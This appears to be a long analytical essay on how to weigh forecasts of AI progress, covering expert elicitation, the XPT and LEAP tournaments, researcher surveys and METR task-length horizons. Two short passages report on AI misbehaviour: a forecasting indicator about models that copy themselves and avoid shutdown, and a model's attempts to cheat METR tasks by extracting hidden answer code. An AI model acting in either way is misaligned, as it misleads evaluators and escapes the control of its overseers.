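The classical model also relies on people who do well on the test questions doing well on the real one, which Hanea and Nane (2021) call one of its main assumptions in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They recommend test questions on the same subject as the target, in exactly the same format, and with answers that come out shortly after the experts respond. For a forecast of how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the test questions could ask about recent years' figures in an official report due the following month. When no such data exist, organisers use questions on neighbouring subjects, but Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts can apply their knowledge to those subjects. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how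 quantities depend on each other.

Test questions for AI timelines could cover how many businesses will report using AI in the next official survey, or how much the price of running a model will fall by spring. The answers would expose overconfidence and show who follows the field closely. But someone could answer every test question well and still be wrong about whether AI can speed up its own development and how quickly firms will adopt it. Forecasts of 2030 differ from forecasts of 2060 mostly on those two points.

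### Skill tests and track records

Organisers face a similar problem in choosing generalist forecasters, since a new panel has no track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a tournament that IARPA launched in 2017. Each season lasted only six to eight months, so the research teams needed to find good forecasters quickly. Participants took psychological tests before they started forecasting. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and the tests were useful when few questions had resolved. As results came in, past accuracy became the better predictor. Weighting forecasters by this information also improved the pooled forecasts on data the researchers had held back.

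Because forecasting gets easier as a question approaches resolution, a simple average of past scores favours people who answer late. Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for timing and used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. The adjusted skill measures worked better than the simpler ones used in many earlier studies.

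The ministry could reasonably give new forecasters a short test and then rely more on their records as questions resolve. But in the XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with beliefs about long-run risks, so picking the most accurate forecasters might not settle which side of a long-range argument to believe.

### Predicting long-run results from short-run ones

When the distant question is about a policy's effect, early results can sometimes stand in for late ones. Suppose the ministry runs a trial of its retraining programme and wants to know what people will earn fifteen years later. It could use older records to work out how qualifications and earnings after two years relate to earnings after fifteen. It could then use the two-year results to predict the later earnings of people in the programme and people outside it. The difference between the two predictions estimates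 the long-run effect. Economists call the combined short-run measures a surrogate index.

The estimate will be wrong if the programme affects long-run earnings in ways that the short-run measures miss. Suppose the programme raises long-run earnings by 10%, with 7 points coming through qualifications and early pay and 3 through professional contacts that nobody measured. The surrogate index would give 7%.

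The results of real trials fit this pattern. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* draws on a project that compared surrogate estimates with the long-run results of nine randomized trials in development economics. The surrogate estimates were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical technique the researchers used. The researchers attribute this bias to missing short-run measures and imperfect predictions of the long-run outcome. Models that predicted long-run outcomes more accurately in the older records were not less biased. The evidence on whether the bias grows with time was inconclusive.

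Surrogate estimates were also more precise, with standard errors about half as large as those from the long-run results. If the long-run trial result has a standard error of 0.10, its typical error will be 0.10, while the surrogate estimate's will be about 0.07, even with its bias. If the trial is large enough to bring the long-run result's standard error down to 0.04, the surrogate estimate is less accurate, with a typical error of about 0.05. The ministry could therefore treat a surrogate estimate as a cautious guess at what its programme will achieve.

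Rethink Priorities also used these data to estimate how fast predictions get worse over time. After correcting for the bias, it found that errors grew gradually and roughly linearly over periods of one to twenty years, though there were too few data to rule out a curve. This is encouraging for programmes that have their effects through stable institutions. But a surrogate index relies on early results being related to later ones as they were in the past, and AI could change that relationship. An accounting qualification earned in 1995 may have been a good predictor of earnings in 2010, but a qualification may predict very little about earnings in 2035 if AI can do the work by then, and researchers could not have learned this from any trial that has already finished.

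### How an early indicator changes a long-range forecast

No past data connect today's events with the automation of office work, so forecasters have to judge the connection themselves. Bayes' rule turns those judgments into a new forecast. Let *A* be automation by 2050 and *B* an early indicator, such as an AI system closing a mid-sized firm's annual accounts without human help by 2028. If the indicator appears, the probability of automation becomes

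P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) / [P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*B* if not *A*)].

Suppose a forecaster gives automation by 2050 a 40% chance. They think an early indicator has a 60% chance of appearing if automation is coming by then and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their forecast should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%, if the indicator appears, and fall to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.48), or 25%, if it doesn't. They expect the indicator to appear with a probability of 36%, so their average future forecast is 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25%, or 40%. This average always equals the current forecast, because anyone who expects to raise their forecast on average should raise it now.

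Three independent indicators like this one would raise the forecast from 40% to about 95%. But if all three appear because of the same improvement in AI models, they provide little more evidence than one, and the forecast should stay near 67%. It is easy to mistake related signs for separate evidence with AI, since a single new model may pass many tests in the same month.

People who agree about what an indicator means may still disagree after seeing it. Suppose the engineer starts at 80% and the other forecaster at 40%, and both think the indicator has a 60% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 20% chance if it won't. If the indicator appears, the engineer moves to 92% and the other forecaster to 67%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 26. If it doesn't appear, the engineer falls to 67% and the other forecaster to 25%, so the gap grows slightly, to about 42 points.

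### Looking for indicators that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It tried to find indicators that would narrow their disagreement. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could change their minds. The organisers picked people for their views, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far superforecasters and AI experts in general disagree.

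Eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls brought the groups only slightly closer. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited policymakers' response to AI after GPT-4's release rather than anything the sceptics had told them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

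Participants and organisers suggested about 250 indicators, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each, they gave the chance that it would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The indicator that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

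Even this indicator would be expected to narrow the gap between two participants, Blake and Yael (both aliases), only slightly. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the worried group, put it at 22.9%. If testers find the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Weighting the two outcomes by a compromise between the pair's forecasts of the finding gives an expected reduction of about one point, or roughly 5%. Most of the expected agreement would come from several years without such a finding.

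The results were weak partly because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that figure to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Seven years is also a small part of the time until 2100. The weak results don't show that the participants were stubborn, or that evidence due after 2030 would be equally weak.

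Each group's most informative indicator for 2030 was a change of mind among people it already trusted. The worried group would have dropped to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. The sceptics would have risen to 1% if the median superforecaster from the XPT reached 5%. This may be sensible, since such people would probably change their minds only for a good reason, but it means forecasters are again relying on each other's opinions. Six other indicators wouldn't have moved the median member of either group, including US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Fast growth may be a poor indicator of extinction but a good one of automation, so the ministry shouldn't borrow indicators chosen for a different question.

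Careful interviews can produce better indicators than the ones people usually discuss. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned interviews with 21 experts and three skilled forecasters into 75 questions about AI. Eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their probability of extinction. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Even the best of them, about AI systems taking away large numbers of people's access to money, voting or housing, would still provide only 3.55% of the information the superforecasters would gain from learning whether extinction happens.

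These measurements show how much people expect to change their minds, not how well an indicator predicts the outcome. Participants sometimes disagreed even about which way a result should move a forecast. Some worried participants thought that a finding of dangerous abilities would mean less time to prepare, while others found it reassuring that testers would have caught the problem early. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the group that is right about 2030 on questions about 2100.

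### Checking a random sample of forecasts

Sometimes the answer to a question is available but expensive to get. Suppose the ministry wants to know how well AI will perform the main tasks of 200 occupations in 2028, but testing each one properly is very expensive. It can collect forecasts for all 200, then test ten occupations chosen at random and pay forecasters for their accuracy on those. Forecasters still do best by answering honestly, since each forecast has a small but fixed chance of being scored. Making the prize twenty times as large as it would be if all 200 were tested keeps the expected reward for effort the same. Lehmann gives the example of asking whether the results of ten scientific studies would hold up if repeated, when there is money to repeat only one.

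The chance of being scored must not depend on the answer. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q*, and the organiser scores the forecast with probability *a* if the event happens and *b* if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the best report is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is *q*. But companies announce their successes, so an organiser may learn that AI has mastered a job sooner than it learns that AI hasn't. If successes are twice as likely as failures to be scored, someone who believes the probability of success is 20% should report 33%.

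Using a lottery to choose which questions count doesn't help when the answers aren't known yet. If the ministry mixes questions about 2028 with questions about 2050, forecasters can see which ones might count within a few years and concentrate on those.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

The ministry can already check forecasts about 2050 for contradictions. Suppose someone gives automation a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050. These can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Changing both figures to 25% would lower, and so improve, the forecaster's total Brier score whatever happens: from 1.13 to 1.125 if automation comes by 2040, from 0.73 to 0.625 if it comes in the following decade, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it hasn't come by 2050.

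Forecasts about indicators allow a similar check. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance overall, an indicator a 50% chance, and the catastrophe a 60% chance if the indicator appears. The last two forecasts imply at least a 30% chance of catastrophe, so the chance without the indicator would have to be −20%, which is impossible. In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probabilities without each indicator from participants' other answers instead of asking for them. This saved time, but it meant they couldn't check whether participants' direct answers would have matched.

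Consistency is also a modest sign of skill. Himmelstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which skilled forecasters tended to be highly consistent. This sign would probably become weaker if the ministry used it to choose its panel, because anyone can correct contradictions with a spreadsheet or an AI model. A consistent forecast can still be badly wrong. A forecaster who gives automation a 1% chance every year and one who is 95% sure it will happen by 2030 can both pass every check.

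## AI forecasts that have already resolved

Some forecasts about AI have now resolved, and only outcomes can show which of two consistent forecasters was closer to the truth. Most of these forecasts looked no more than three years ahead, so they can't show directly who is right about 2050. But unlike Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders, they concern the ministry's own subject.

### A disagreement that four months of debate did not close

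Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the XPT, a forecasting tournament with 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among them, while some accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants worked through four stages, in which they also predicted each other's forecasts and could earn money by persuading others.

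Karger and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months of discussion. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

Some participants blamed the format for how little people changed their views. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the details by the time they came. Another had wanted video calls instead of comment threads. The later adversarial collaboration used calls, but its two sides barely changed their views either.

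The two groups also differed in ways mostly unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The experts' higher figures may therefore partly reflect who was willing to spend months debating human extinction.

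The people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. They expected similar things over the next few years but very different things over the century, so early results were always unlikely to settle their disagreement.

### Ahead on AI, behind on hydrogen

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four concerned how well AI would do on tests: MATH, competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the results.

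| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. The four results are not independent, because the same few advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If together they carry only as much information as a single typical result, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. A ministry that had trusted the two groups equally on AI tests would then give the experts three quarters of the weight.

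Over all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

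Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the middle of a group to roughly its 84th percentile. The median forecast may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak. Over these three years, a ministry could have extended the trend at no cost and done at least as well as by consulting a crowd or an expert.

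### Why short-run accuracy did not settle the argument

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks. The tournament therefore supports neither the claim that the best forecasters dismiss the danger from AI nor the claim that they share the experts' alarm.

A correlation near zero can still hide a real relationship, because a short list of questions measures skill badly. Statisticians call the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, instead of luck, the reliability of the scores. If people's long-range estimates are recorded without error, then

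observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

With 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.4 and the scores had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.28, and the institute would probably have noticed it. With a reliability of 0.1, it would be about 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The reliability could well be near 0.1, because there were only 38 questions on a handful of subjects, and many were about rare events to which nearly everybody gave a low probability.

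Combining the subjects could also have hidden a link between worry about AI and accuracy on the AI questions. People who expect technology to advance quickly would have done better on those questions and worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. If they also worry more about AI, the two effects could have cancelled out, which would explain why overall accuracy is unrelated to worry. Four AI results, all surprises in the same direction, are too few to test this properly.

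### Researchers' milestones, graded and regraded

In 2016, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. 352 people responded, and she repeated the questions in summer 2022. Scott Alexander graded both surveys in his 2023 post *Through a Glass Darkly* and reached opposite verdicts on them.

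The 2016 researchers' forecasts looked remarkably accurate. By Alexander's count, six milestones had come before their median date and six after. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Their forecast of 2023 for the history essay was exactly right.

The forecasts of the researchers surveyed in 2022 looked very poor. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none after. Eight of the nine arrived so early that the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it. Three had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more within about three months, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

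Alexander argues that the researchers were judging how hard each task sounded, not really forecasting dates. In both years they put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years away and the hardest around fifty. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Someone who answered "about seven years" both times would look right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022, despite having known no more the first time.

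Alexander calls the grading "hard and subjective", and his own grades are inconsistent. He counts two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached when scoring the 2016 survey but as unreached when scoring the 2022 one. Counting them as unreached in both surveys would remove two of the six early arrivals from 2016 and make those researchers look a little too optimistic instead of perfectly balanced. A disputed grade or two would hardly change the result for the 2022 survey, where nine milestones arrived early and none arrived late.

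The 2016 survey also looks less accurate now than when Alexander assessed it, using only what had happened, or should have happened, by 2023. The researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the forecast was about forty years too late. The 2022 researchers said 2037, still more than ten years too late. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar rewards, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, less than two years after that forecast.

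These results are a reason for caution about relying on a date of 2050. The forecasts that looked accurate in 2023 were mostly for tasks expected within a decade. The mathematics forecast, which had a similar horizon to the ministry's question, was the least accurate. Other distant milestones remain open, and the next may come later than forecast. But the error shows that a median several decades away can reflect little more than forecasters' impression that a task is very hard.

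### Better forecasts one year ahead

People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year's results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped score the 421 entries. The survey's benchmarks covered machine learning research (RE-Bench), fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), hacking contests (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

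| Measure | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exact, one was too high, and the one for Cybench was clearly wrong. Some forecasters had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which was sensible but turned out to be wrong. The crowd did worse on effects outside the laboratory. It underestimated revenue by almost half, and it expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave an out-of-date starting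 figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, typical forecasters would have predicted about $19 billion at most.

Most members of this crowd had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so it was not a representative sample. Their success on benchmarks might mean that they understood the field, or that they were optimistic and progress that year was fast. The more optimistic members, who expected such machines by 2030, were about as accurate as those who expected them later, though the latter were slightly ahead by a margin that could be chance.

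Epoch AI suggests that people expect distant dates for different reasons. Some think progress on benchmarks will slow. Others, such as Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that it brings full automation much closer. Lifland and Erdil could therefore make the same forecasts for next year's tests and still differ by decades on the ministry's question.

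Results on Metaculus also suggest that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects, or at least that the site's AI questions are. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site that compared the crowd forecast with a simple formula based on how often an event had happened before. The crowd's advantage over the formula was 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI and 1.25 on all questions.

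### Who was too slow in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that advanced AI might well arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main exception and were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a forecaster would have been fairly accurate by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

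Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a LEAP panelist, forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, both higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

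He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent burst of progress would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a steady number of points. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just made the first step may be closer to making the second than it appears.

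Todd's scoring has a bias that he doesn't discuss. If someone predicts a score for the end of 2026, a result in September can show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. A count taken before the deadline therefore finds more forecasts that were too low than too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out to be too high. The bias can't explain the error on FrontierMath, which was far too big, but it makes the general verdict look more uniform than it will in January. Todd also selected the forecasts himself, and many of the company leaders' remarks came without probabilities, so his ranking is a judgment and not a table of Brier scores.

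The leaders' good showing also deserves some caution because they see models before anyone else. This is an advantage in six-month forecasts but may help much less in ten-year ones, since nobody has seen the models that will exist by then. If the leaders' optimism grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, Hassabis's two to three years would become anything from two to nine. There is no evidence yet on whether it grows this way.

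Forecasters were too slow about some things, but most expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right about that. This is arguably the most relevant result on his list for the ministry, which is planning how to train accountants.

### A forecast that lasted eighteen days

LEAP's spring 2026 survey is a rare case in which experts, superforecasters and the public all answered the same question about AI progress and it resolved almost at once. The question concerned a measure kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and each task's length is the time they take. Researchers then fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and use it to find the length at which the model should succeed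 80% of the time.

When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel's answers nearly match an extension of the wrong trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, about one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. More recent models had been doubling theirs about every four months, which would give 6.4 hours. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, still thought in October that he was on track. Extending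 a trend did well in the XPT, but choosing which past period to extend takes judgment.

Some good forecasters of AI were wrong too. Cotra, who came third among the 421 entrants in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a model was estimated to have a horizon of about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

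Later figures leave little doubt that the panel's medians were too low, though they don't give an exact final value. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. It doesn't give the success rate, and a model that finishes such tasks half the time will have a much shorter horizon at 80%. If the 80% horizon has doubled at the same pace since May, it passed eight hours in early October and will be near 14 hours at the end of the year. The median expert had expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

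The question will be awkward to resolve strictly. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The November update uses a different set of tasks, and its title says that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

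Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A panelist could reasonably have expected growth to slow once models had passed the easier range, but it apparently didn't.

How much these horizons matter to the ministry is a separate dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam extrapolated from other benchmarks for September, with figures from actual work inside AI companies. The extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizons on that work at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because the 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation, not a METR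 measurement. But METR's own new tests also suggest that the horizons overstate what models can do in actual work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. An accountant's work includes both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that, like designing evaluations, need judgment, and nearly all the resolved forecasts concern the first kind.

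### Expertise or optimism?

This record could be read as a reason to give experts extra weight on AI. They gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results in the XPT, and Todd ranks them ahead over the following years. A plausible explanation is that generalists who start from base rates usually expect the next three years to resemble the last three, while people who work with the models know what is about to come out.

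The other reading is that progress was fast, which favored anyone who expected it to be. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI but always guessed high would also have beaten the superforecasters on those four questions. The XPT's experts also guessed high on hydrogen and carbon capture, and that made their forecasts less accurate. That comparison isn't decisive, because hydrogen specialists and machine learning specialists have different blind spots. But the researchers in Grace's surveys were machine learning specialists, and in 2022 they expected much slower progress than occurred.

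Someone with deep knowledge of a field could misjudge its overall speed, but should have a better idea of what comes next. The proliferation experts in Tetlock's study showed real knowledge because they could tell which countries would build nuclear bombs and which wouldn't. AI researchers haven't shown a comparable ability. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so when it began writing essays.

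The LEAP result also makes it harder to rank the two groups. On task length, superforecasters were marginally closer than experts for the end of 2026 and two years closer on when it would reach eight hours. They may have learned from their earlier misses. If so, the XPT's 2022 forecasts are a poor guide to how similar people would forecast now, and a ministry that cut superforecasters' weight to a quarter would be adjusting for a mistake they had already corrected.

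The evidence seems good enough to lean towards experts' forecasts of which tests AI will pass in the next two or three years, provided that someone checks them against the recent trend. It gives much weaker support for preferring their forecasts for 2050, which depend on questions that no benchmark has yet covered.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Those two are closer to the ministry's concerns than olympiad medals. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Both groups thought this unlikely, with superforecasters giving it a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by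 9 to 1; otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

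## What panels, surveys and individual modellers say about AI timelines

There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a question about it has to specify who will decide whether it exists. The XPT left that decision to Bostrom, and LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 left it to a majority vote of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system on sale that can, at a limited cost, outperform 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

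### Turning the panel's date into a probability

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition. Multiplying the chance for a given year by 80% gives the overall chance of AGI by that year.

| By | Experts' chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
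|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057, so anyone who takes 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance of arriving is about seven years too early. By the same method, the chance that AGI will arrive before the ministry's fifteen-year overhaul ends in 2041 is roughly 24%.

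Multiplying medians is only an approximation. For example, one expert might be certain that AGI will arrive this century and give a 50% chance that, if so, it comes by 2050. A second might answer 80% and 90%, and a third 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 50%. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median would avoid the problem.

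The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how far the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation in earlier forecasts. If the same split holds for AGI forecasts, pooling the experts' distributions would widen the range by a factor of about 1.4, to roughly 2034 to 2071. The date by which the ministry faces a 20% chance of AGI would then move from 2039 to 2034.

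A footnote in the institute's post words the milestone differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version demands more skill but drops the cost limit and the requirement that the system cover every occupation.

### Forecasting a vote

Because panelists decide the outcome, their forecasts are partly predictions of how the panel will vote. A panelist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040, but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. The institute has announced monthly surveys through 2028, so it isn't clear who would be voting in 2045.

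Doubts about the voters also change the probabilities. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *p* and thinks the panel has a chance *e* of reaching the wrong verdict either way, the right forecast of the vote is

*p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*).

With a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, a belief of 20% becomes a forecast of 26%, and a belief of 80% becomes 74%.

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people confuse a forecast of opinion with a forecast of events. The panel's 2025 report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates the difference with an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.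 If progress is rapid, the expert thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice and expects about 85% of panelists to choose it. If progress isn't rapid, the expert puts both figures at 20%.

| Question | Expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

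The last answer assumes that the organiser scores forecasts by squared error, as LEAP did. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

On the same assumptions, an expert who predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 5%. But many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. We can't tell which question panelists were answering when they gave the forecasts that average 23%.

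The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original version had already spread, and in December 2025 Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the figure as a 23% chance.

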